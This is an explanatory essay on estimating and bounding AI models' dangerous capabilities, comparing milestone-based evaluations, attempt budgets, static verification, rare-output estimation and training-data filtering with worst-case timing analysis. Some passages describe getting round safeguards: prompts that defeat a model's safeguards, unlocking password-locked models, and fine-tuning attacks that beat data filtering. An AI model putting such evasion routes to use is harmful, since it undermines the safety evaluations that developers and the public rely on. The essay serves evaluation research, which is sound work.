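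The method produced sound bounds for all ten benchmark programs on which an established static tool had failed or timed out. But Frontull and colleagues guarantee a bound only for the inputs they covered. If a program did extra work on lists of five or more elements, a formula fitted to lists of up to four would be too low for the longer lists, and the error would not be detectable from the data.

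### A guaranteed limit on work but not on time

*Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) shows how much engineers can learn about a program's running time by combining a guaranteed count of steps with measured times. The paper analyses a scan matcher from Autoware, a system for self-driving vehicles, in a version rewritten in the programming language Rust. The matcher locates the vehicle by matching each laser scan of the surroundings to a map. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds, so a match that takes longer is late.

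The rewritten matcher accepts at most 2,000 points per scan, compares each point with at most 64 nearby map features, and makes at most 31 passes. It therefore performs at most 2,000 × 64 × 31 = 3,968,000 comparisons. The program enforces these limits. It returns an error if a scan has too many points, and if it finds a 65th nearby feature, it ignores it and marks the match as unreliable. Takano also constructed an input that needs exactly 3,968,000 comparisons, so the limit is no higher than it has to be.

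Takano then timed ten inputs, most of them designed to be slow, 3,000 times each. The longest run took 610.5 milliseconds in Rust and 988.2 in the original C++ version. In a separate replay of a real drive, the longest match in Rust took 57.2 milliseconds, and no point in the recording had more than 10 nearby features.

The measurements suggest that multiplying the limit of 3,968,000 comparisons by a measured time per comparison would not give a safe bound on running time, and Takano did not do this. The input with the longest Rust run needed about 9 percent fewer comparisons than the limit, yet that run took 22 milliseconds more than the longest run at the limit. The matcher also spends time searching the map and on other work, and Takano could not reliably separate these times because the counts of comparisons and searches rose and fell almost together. When Takano fitted the time per operation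 to all the inputs but one and used the results to predict the Rust time of the one left out, the worst error was 97 percent.

Takano also fitted extreme-value tails to the measured times, having decided to report an extrapolation only if successive times were independent and the fitted curve matched the data already collected. The correlation between nearby runs reached 0.74, where independent runs would have given about 0.03, and one of the 18 fits did not match its data. Takano therefore published no estimate of the time that one run in a billion would exceed. The result is a guaranteed limit on the amount of work and a record of measured times, but no guaranteed limit on time.

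A developer who offers an AI model as an online service could enforce a limit in the same way, such as a cap on attempts per account. The developer would still need tests to estimate how far each attempt is likely to get.

### Splitting a dangerous task into milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the closest counterpart for AI agents, the milestone method, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Testers split a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They prepare the situation an agent would be in at the start of each step, run the agent from there several times, and record how often it completes the step. They then multiply the success rates:

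P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given step k − 1)

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance at each of four steps, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs. In 400 complete runs, testers would have only a 4 percent chance of seeing any success. If they instead ran each step 100 times, they would see about ten successes per step, and the standard error of the product of the four success rates would be about 64 percent of its true value. This estimate would be rough but usually of the right order of magnitude. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that dividing a task this way never increases the variance of the estimate, as long as the agent can complete the task only by completing those steps in that order.

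When the agent could not complete a step, Phuong and colleagues brought in an expert. The agent proposes several next actions, a computer ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each, and the expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action ranked i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the top-ranked action is right. A task with ten trivial steps would therefore get an estimate of at most one in 1,024, although the agent might complete it nearly every time.

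### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that the agents could complete, so they could compare the estimates with the results of complete runs. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted most of the harder tasks and GPT-3.5 the easier ones. The researchers ran each complete task and each step 100 times, starting later steps from situations that the agent had itself reached.

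The complete runs were scored in two ways. Under strict scoring, the agent had to submit the right answer at every step, in order. Under outcome scoring, only the final answer counted. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of steps.

| Task | Steps | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper limit | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
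| Debugging a program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales data | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

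Under strict scoring, the method's interval contained the success rate of the complete runs for nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome scoring, it contained the rate for three, and the agent's success rate was above the upper limit for the other seven. For the marathon and Collatz tasks, the gap was less than two percentage points, which could be chance, because a rate measured in 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. The gaps of 26 points for the freon task and 31 for the scavenger hunt are far too large to be chance.

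The script task is the most relevant to concerns about dangerous abilities, because success there was rare. The milestone estimate was 0.1 percent, but the agent produced the right final answer in 3 percent of complete runs and succeeded in 1 percent under strict scoring. Even the estimate's upper limit was below the strict rate. Few of the agent's attempts at the first step had succeeded, and those had left poor starting points for the next. When the researchers instead started the next step from a solution written by a person, that change alone raised the estimate about fortyfold, to 4.3 percent, well above the strict rate.

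The expert method did much worse. Its estimate for the freon task was 0.2 percent, while the agent's outcome score was 91 percent. For repeated doubling, its estimate was 0.4 percent, about what halving 100 percent eight times would give, while the true value was 96 percent. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the method is too unreliable for safety decisions.

These tests were small and used models from 2024, and most of the tasks were far easier than a dangerous one. But the errors under outcome scoring have a cause that does not depend on the model. The milestone method counts only successes that follow the planned steps, while an agent may succeed in another way. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where an agent could fix several faults in any order. Harder and more open-ended tasks usually offer more such choices, so the underestimates could well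 be larger for them.

### Whether a failure erases progress

The milestone estimate concerns a single trial, but an attacker can try repeatedly. The risk then depends on what the agent loses when a step fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They give the agent a budget of B attempts at a task with k steps, where an attempt is one try at one step.

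Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same small probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. That run of successes could start at almost any of the B attempts, and each possible run has probability p^k, so the chance of completing the task is about

B × p^k

If the agent keeps every step it has completed, the k successes can be spread over the B attempts in any way. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

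(Bp)^k / k!

Both formulas assume many attempts and a small chance of completion. With four steps and 100 attempts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of completion is about one in ten billion if each failure erases all progress and about four in a million if the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first chance and multiplies the second by about sixteen.

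Many real tasks lie in between, and an agent that fails may have to restart a difficult stretch but keep what it finished earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the saved points checkpoints. The table shows how many tests, in total over four steps, an agent would have to fail for a developer to show with 97.5 percent confidence that, with a million attempts, it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing the task. The figure for a checkpoint halfway comes from their formula.

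| After a failure, the agent | Approximate chance of completion | Failed tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the beginning | Bp⁴ | 1,200 |
| Returns to a checkpoint halfway | B²p⁴/2 | 31,000 |
| Keeps every completed step | B⁴p⁴/24 | 16 million |

Checkpoints also affect which steps are worth testing. Suppose an agent must complete three steps in a row and, after a checkpoint, one more. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of success at each step and makes 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly complete the single step but has only about a one in 100,000 chance of completing the three in a row. Testing the single step therefore barely tightens the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the risk to be certified is very small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the steps in stretches that remain hard.

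These guarantees hold only if the testers fix the test plan in advance and the agent never succeeds at a tested step. If it succeeds even once, the testers need a different calculation.

### What forty failures certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to results that Phuong and colleagues had published for Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The tests concerned self-proliferation, such as an AI agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Without expert help, each model failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single complete trial would succeed. They calculated this limit by Bayesian updating, starting from the assumption that all success rates were equally likely, and made no claim about repeated trials.

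The reanalysis asks how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. It starts by ruling out any set of success rates that would produce forty failures less than 2.5 percent of the time. One step could have a success rate as high as 31 percent, but only if the other three had rates of zero, and the agent could then never finish. The product of the four rates is largest when all are equal:

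(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.088 and p⁴ ≈ 0.00006

If every failure erases all progress, a run of four successes can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possibilities. The chance of completion is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1 percent up to 169 attempts. This count slightly overestimates the chance, because it includes runs starting at attempts where the agent would already have been partway through the task. A computer-assisted proof that used the exact probabilities raised the limit to 185 attempts. The same forty failures also support the 1 percent bound for 166 complete trials, each lasting until the agent fails or finishes.

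If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. At 8.8 percent per attempt, the chance of this is about 0.8 percent in ten attempts and 1.2 percent in eleven. The same forty failures are therefore enough to certify only ten attempts.

Which of these answers is right depends on the task, and the test results alone cannot show it. An intruder whom the defenders detect and lock out may have to start again. An agent writing software can usually save its files after each step, and a person helping it can restore them. A developer should therefore assume that the agent keeps its progress unless there is evidence otherwise. On that assumption, forty tests support only ten attempts, which is too few to say much about a persistent attacker.

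### The transport assumption, step by step

The certified budgets apply to real use only under the transport assumption. For a task with several steps, the assumption must hold for each step and after every possible history. An agent's chance of completing the next step must be no higher than the chance measured from the prepared situation, whatever the agent has already tried, remembered or learned from its user. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also require that the agent cannot skip a step or reach the goal another way, and that failures erase progress as they do in the model. They stress that the tests do not check these conditions.

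Skipping one step can greatly increase the risk. If an agent has an 8.8 percent chance of completing each of four steps, its chance of completing all four in a row is about 0.006 percent. If it can do without one of them, that chance rises to about 0.07 percent, more than eleven times as high.

An alternative route can matter even more, because it may not involve any of the difficult steps. Suppose the planned route to some goal works once in 10,000 trials and an overlooked shortcut works once in 100. The milestone estimate will be about a hundred times too low, however precisely the testers measured each step. Hybrid timing analysis handles branching better because the code contains every path the program can take, and the computer searches all of them. Testers can list several routes to a dangerous goal, bound the risk of each and add the bounds, but they have no equivalent of the code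 to show that their list is complete.

Correlated successes are harder to notice, since each step can look as difficult as the tests suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that determines whether all of an agent's attempts in one campaign succeed or all fail. For an AI model, the factor might be whether the user has found a prompt that gets round the safeguards. Suppose that 8.8 percent of users have such a prompt and that it works at every step. Tests of separate steps, each with a newly drawn user, would show an 8.8 percent success rate at each one. Multiplying the rates for four steps gives an estimate of 0.006 percent for the whole task, but 8.8 percent of users would complete it, each in only four attempts.

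Forty failures would not rule this case out at 97.5 percent confidence. If it held, the risk over 169 attempts would be almost nine times the claimed maximum of 1 percent. Testers can run several steps with the same user and prompt to check whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

The assumption also fails if agents improve with practice, since a step can then become easier after several failures. Barnett and Thiergart raise the concern that a model may learn while working on a task. The assumption fails too if agents get a larger token budget per attempt in real use than in the tests, since AISI found that larger budgets raise success rates.

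A developer who does not trust the test rates can allow for higher ones, as with the factor ρ for single tasks. If real success rates could be twice the tested ones at each of four steps, the risk of a complete run could be sixteen times as high (2⁴), because the method multiplies the rates. The certified budget when failures erase all progress would fall from 169 attempts to 13. Hybrid timing analysis adds the times of the blocks instead, so doubling every block's time only doubles the bound.

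### From rare successes to the model of the task

The milestone method greatly reduces the number of tests needed to account for chance. To certify 166 complete trials at the same risk and confidence, testers using only complete runs would need about 61,000 failures. With four milestones, they need forty short tests. The whole saving comes from assuming that an agent must succeed separately at all four steps, so the method replaces uncertainty that more complete runs could have reduced with uncertainty about whether that assumption is right.

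More tests of the same steps cannot settle this. If testers recorded a hundred failures at each step instead of ten, the largest plausible success rate per step would fall from 8.8 percent to about 0.9 percent, and the certified budget when failures erase all progress would rise from 169 attempts to about 1.4 million. But if the agent could also take a shortcut that works once in 1,000 tries, it would almost certainly reach the goal well before using up that budget, and none of the four hundred tests would have let it try the shortcut.

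Complete runs scored only by outcome could reveal such a shortcut, because they count success by any route. But this method needs many more trials, and even three hundred failures would not rule out this shortcut. Testers can learn more from a small number of complete runs by reading what the agent did in each one. If the agent skips a milestone or starts on an unexpected route, the task model is incomplete, even if the agent fails in the end.

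## Static analysis: bounds derived without running the system

Hybrid analysis relies on tests to find the longest running time of each block. Static analysis calculates those times instead, so its bound does not depend on any test. This works well for simple processors, and researchers have tried several similar methods for neural networks.

### How static timing analysis reaches a sound bound

*Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) describes the steps of static analysis. The tool reads the machine code rather than the source code, because the compiler decides which instructions run. It first reconstructs the control flow, which is a map of the instructions that can follow each other. It then calculates the range of values each register could hold, which memory addresses the program could read, and how often each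 loop could repeat. From this it works out what the cache and the pipeline (the hardware that processes several instructions at once) could contain at each point. Finally, it finds the longest path, much as hybrid analysis does.

The cache step shows how a tool can cover every possible run without listing them all. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* describes a "must" set of memory blocks that are certain to be in the cache at some point in the program, and a "may" set of blocks that could be there. Suppose a cache holds two blocks and discards the one that has gone unused for longest. Two paths through the program meet, one leaving blocks x and y in the cache and the other leaving y and z. The must set then contains only y, and the may set contains x, y and z. If the program next reads y, the tool can count a fast read. If it reads a block in neither set, the tool counts a slow read. If it reads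 x, which may or may not be in the cache, the tool has to allow for a slow read even though some runs will have a fast one.

However, assuming a slow read is not always safe, because a fast read can sometimes make the whole run take longer. After a fast read, the processor may predict the wrong branch and load instructions that push useful blocks out of the cache. A slow read can delay the processor long enough to prevent this. Engineers call this effect a timing anomaly. Because of it, the tool has to follow both possibilities whenever it cannot exclude one, and for a processor with many such features it may have to track millions of states for a short stretch of code. The tool also cannot simply calculate the time with no slow reads and add a fixed penalty for each one that could occur.

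The resulting bounds can still be tight. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* describes a trial on twelve tasks from Airbus, each with several million instructions. The static bounds were about 15 percent above the longest observed times. Since the true worst case must lie between the two, the bounds were at most about 15 percent too high. They were also roughly midway between the observed times and Airbus's own estimates, which must therefore have been about 30 percent above the observed times. Airbus made those estimates by adding a safety margin to measurements, a method that does not guarantee an upper bound.

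### The hardware model

The guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers model the processor. They build the model from manuals, conversations with designers and sometimes experiments on the chip. The first usable tool took about 14 person-years to develop, and adapting it to another complex processor took a lot of work. The analysis also assumes that nothing interrupts the program, unless the engineers calculate the effect of interruptions separately.

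Some processors are much harder to predict than others. The one in the Airbus trial had such an unusual rule for discarding cache blocks that the tool could predict only a quarter of the cache's contents. Engineers can avoid this by designing processors to be predictable. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* describes a pipeline that handles instructions strictly in order, which reduced average performance by 6 to 7 percent but made the analysis about ten times more efficient.

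Multicore processors make the problem worse because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and caches. One program can slow another's reads, and the order in which the cores get access is not fixed in advance. Rapita Systems argued in 2019 that nobody could build an accurate enough model of such a processor, partly because manufacturers keep design details secret. It reported static bounds more than 200 times higher than the measured figures, though this was an extreme case. Rapita sells measurement tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But *Real Time Spent on Real Time*, written by a founder of a rival company that sells static analysis, claims the problem is essentially solved only for single-core processors. Researchers were still trying to tighten bounds for shared caches in *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025).

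### Verifying a network's outputs

The developer of a neural network has every weight, and the network only does fixed arithmetic on its input. Formal verification uses this to prove that every input in some set leads to an output with some property. A typical proof shows that no small change to the pixels of a particular image will change the label the network gives it.

A simple method replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0. But a tool that tracks only each neuron's range gives an output range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't track that the two neurons are always equal. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. But the number of pieces doubles with each input whose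 range is halved, so ten inputs give 1,024 pieces and a hundred give about 10^30. Practical tools use better methods but still have to trade precision against computing time.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that verification methods worked only if the network had few enough neurons or only a few of its inputs could vary. Researchers have continued to develop verification tools since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using hardware of equal cost. The organisers also defined a standard format for stating the property a tool has to prove.

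When such a proof succeeds, it holds for every input in the set, with no allowance for error. For a bound on a language model's capability, the property might be that no prompt of up to 100 tokens makes the model write a working exploit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the proof would have to cover about 10^470 prompts, and someone would have to define "a working exploit" in the standard format.

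### Proofs based on how a model works

A proof could be much shorter if researchers understood how the network reaches its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had one layer and had to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It found that the models paid much more attention to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to.

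A computer can find a model's exact accuracy by trying all 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers. Gross and colleagues looked for ways to prove a lower bound on the accuracy with less computation. In one proof, they showed that a model must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers. For the list 5, 9, 2, 7, they need to check only lists made from 9, 7 and 5 and lists made from 9, 7 and 2, with 7 always last. For shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the model with simplified versions and assumed the worst about the difference. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

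| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group these lists and assume the worst within each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify one part of the model, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Simplify the same part, with a cruder limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

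Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a valid bound for any model of this type, so a wrong account of how the model works can make the bound looser but not false. This is a great advantage over most explanations of neural networks, which can be convincing but wrong.

The bounds are lower bounds on accuracy, but a developer worried about danger needs an upper bound. In principle, the same method could provide one, because it works for any measure of performance. For example, a proof that a model fails at a dangerous task at least 90 percent of the time would also show that it succeeds at most 10 percent of the time. But when the errors in such a proof become too large, it gives no useful upper bound, because it shows only that the model fails at least 0 percent of the time.

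Errors become large because they can build up from one part of a model to the next. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for this. If e is the largest possible error after the previous layer, the error after the next layer is at most

K × e + d

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an error and d is the new error that it adds. If K is 2 and d is 0.01 at every layer, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their one-layer models, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

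*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. It used a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features. The largest model for which it reports the proof's errors in detail has 33 million parameters and writes simple English stories. The method gave an informative bound for individual layers of a certain type, but not for the whole model. Training the crosscoder differently reduced one source of error. The most important feature then accounted for 80 percent of the activity at each neuron on average, up from 30 percent, but the crosscoder's descriptions of the model became about 20 percent less accurate.

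### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Methods that estimate a probability without guaranteeing a bound can handle larger problems. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would produce a particular token that appeared on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to see most of these outputs even once. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

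One method estimates how often a model would produce a rare token. It records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. This works if the two parts vary independently, which is assumed but not proven. Because the method relies on that assumption and starts from real runs, it is closer to the fitted tails of probabilistic estimation than to static timing analysis.

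Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, gave better estimates. Wu and Hilton are still interested in using internal activity because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output can still be estimated by treating the hash as random.

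*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a further method on models with the same numbers of layers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so a probability of one in a billion might become nine successive steps of one in ten. This resembles the milestone method, but the steps are thresholds in the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate rare events. Overestimating is the preferable error when bounding a danger, but this tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough. The new method doesn't guarantee this either, because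 it relies on a fitted approximation of the model's internal activity.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since turned to simpler networks. In 2025 its goal became to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can, according to its *Competing with sampling*. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate description of the whole input distribution through the network, layer by layer, and never runs the network on a particular input. This is much closer to how a timing tool handles its sets of possible cache contents, but it produces an estimate rather than a bound.

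The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) is for wide networks with random weights. The paper lists very deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, compared with billions in current language models. The Center would consider matching random sampling on that network "a major research breakthrough".

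### What a transformer can compute

Some theorems apply to transformers of any size. They treat a transformer as a circuit of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes this comparison as apt because a transformer processes its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are true.

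*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that one forward pass of a transformer (the computation that produces one token) can only solve problems in TC0. This result assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. No such transformer could therefore solve a problem outside TC0 in a single pass, at least once the input was long enough. One likely example is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that transformers probably cannot do this directly, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

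Those assumptions are widely believed but unproven. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving a problem is outside a standard version of TC0 would immediately establish a limit on transformers. It leaves open whether the problem it studies, which concerns how mastery of one concept depends on mastery of others, is outside that class.

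The limit also nearly disappears when a model can write out its reasoning before answering. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can do a long calculation one step at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains that this takes transformers beyond TC0 if a standard conjecture is true. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps can grow as any power of the input length. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. That covers most of what people use computers for, so an upper bound of P hardly restricts what a model could do to a power grid.

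Even the stricter limit is hard to apply to a particular model, because it describes how difficulty grows with input length but does not give the length at which that model starts to fail. A large model might handle every network of links that an attacker cares about. It could also write and run a short program to check the connections. The theorems are more useful for judging what a model can do without writing down its reasoning, which is the subject of *Ceiling of a Task*.

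### Removing knowledge from the training data

Just as engineers can design a processor to be easier to analyse, developers can try to build a model so that it never acquires a dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on data with relevant documents removed.

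The filter first looked for suspicious terms. In the strictest version, it removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the model trained on everything, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

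O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subjects. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. A single example was often enough to unlock the password-locked models because they still had the ability, but an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning.

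The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

Filtering resembles static analysis because it supports an argument based on how the model was built. The developers removed the relevant documents, so the model could not learn their contents and therefore lacks the knowledge. None of these steps is guaranteed. If a training set contained 100,000 relevant documents and the filter caught 99 percent, 1,000 would remain. A model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and a larger model might be better at this than one with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien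 and colleagues therefore had to check the result with tests, which have the same limits as any other tests. They fine-tuned on at most 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the original training data, and an attacker with the weights could continue for longer.

The experiment still provides good evidence for a conditional bound. A developer could argue that a filtered model will not give an amateur this knowledge if the amateur cannot fine-tune it extensively and doesn't already have the documents. The bound would not cover a model with web search unless the search tool also filtered its results. It would also be much harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software requires largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

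### The dispute over provable guarantees

Some researchers think that developers should aim for much stronger evidence than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, points out that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and argues that AI systems may soon be just as critical. It argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. It describes such guarantees as a plausible research goal, and argues that systems with them could remain competitive with those without.

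The case for proof is strongest when an attacker is looking for exceptions, because a proof that covered every prompt would rule them out. In Angell and colleagues' tests, for example, some rewordings of a prompt made a harmful answer far more likely.

Such a proof would need a formal specification of what the system must not do, a model of the world in which it acts, and a way to check the system against both. A year earlier, Bensalem and colleagues doubted that machine learning could meet these requirements. They argued that engineers can sometimes make ordinary software very reliable because they have a specification to build to, whereas developers use machine learning largely for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, in open environments that keep changing. They added that failures in trained networks are so easy to find that it is hard to believe any such network is perfect, and concluded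 that existing work could not achieve provable guarantees.

Dangerous capabilities are especially hard to specify. Whether a model can help an amateur break into a power grid depends on the amateur, the grid, the text the model writes and what the amateur does with it. Wu and Hilton suggest getting around part of this problem by letting another model define the property. "The model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This definition is mathematically precise, but a proof would have to cover both networks, and it would be about GPT-4's verdicts rather than about bugs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train models until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small. That plan also needs a mathematically defined function to score a model's outputs or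 their effects on the world.

The history of timing analysis supports the critics' doubts about modeling the world. Timing analysis only has to model one processor, which people designed, yet multicore chips have made even that too complicated to model well. A model of how people and computer networks would respond to an AI system would have to cover far more, without a manual to work from.

But a regulator could accept that nobody can prove a capability bound for a current model and still require developers to justify high confidence in some other way. Bensalem and colleagues themselves want rigorous statistical guarantees that would combine analysis of the network with tests of the whole system. The critics seem right that no one can currently derive a useful upper bound on a large language model's dangerous capabilities from its weights. The advocates can reasonably reply that the lack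 of a proof doesn't make such models safer, and is a reason to be more cautious about releasing them.

### Chance and the truth of the assumptions

Static timing analysis removes chance by covering every input and every starting state of the hardware. Some caches choose at random which block to discard. *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* (2010) points out that an engineer can cover this randomness too, by treating such a cache as if it never held the needed block.

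This approach fails for a language model that picks its tokens partly at random. Such a model normally gives every possible token some chance, however small, so in the worst case its random choices could produce any text, including a perfect exploit. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by having their models always pick the most likely token, so only the input was random. For a model that samples its tokens, a useful static bound would have to limit a probability, for example by showing that no prompt has more than a one in a million chance of producing a working exploit. The output would still vary by chance between uses, but nobody would have to estimate the probability from a limited number of trials.

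What remains is epistemic uncertainty about the assumptions. If a bound is certain to hold when all its assumptions are true, then

P(the bound is wrong) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

Even if a bound is proven, the proof may depend on five assumptions, each of which engineers are 99 percent sure is true. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 5 percent. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it is far above the one-in-a-billion limit that some aircraft systems must meet.

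The reasoning can also be wrong. *Real Time Spent on Real Time* describes an analysis meant to show that a memory block, once loaded, would stay in the cache. Its inventors overlooked the cache's limited capacity, so the analysis could treat a block as still cached when the processor might already have discarded it. The inventors never built the analysis into their commercial tool, and other researchers later corrected it.

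Tests can expose mistakes in a static analysis. If the analysis gives a limit of 110 microseconds and a correctly timed run takes 115, an assumption is false or the analysis contains an error. A million runs below 110 are much weaker evidence that the analysis is right.

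## Does more testing always add confidence?

A test result that fits a claim usually makes the claim more likely, but the same result may also fit a more worrying explanation. If a model keeps failing a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not know how to elicit that ability. Another failure adds confidence that the model is incapable only if failure is more likely when the model lacks the ability than when it has it.

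### Fifty failures and five easy tasks

Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is capable of some dangerous task. They also think, independently of that, that there is a 10 percent chance that their elicitation is inadequate. A capable model succeeds in 10 percent of trials with adequate elicitation and in none with inadequate elicitation. An incapable model never succeeds. These invented numbers give four possible situations:

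| Situation | Probability before testing | Chance that n trials all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, adequate elicitation | 0.18 | 0.9^n |
| Capable, inadequate elicitation | 0.02 | 1 |
| Incapable, adequate elicitation | 0.72 | 1 |
| Incapable, inadequate elicitation | 0.08 | 1 |

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after the tests. The testers multiply each starting probability by the chance of the result they saw, then divide by the total so that the four probabilities again add up to 1:

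P(capable, after n failures) = (0.18 × 0.9^n + 0.02) / (0.18 × 0.9^n + 0.82)

P(inadequate elicitation, after n failures) = 0.10 / (0.18 × 0.9^n + 0.82)

| Failures | Model is capable | Elicitation is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 11.3% |
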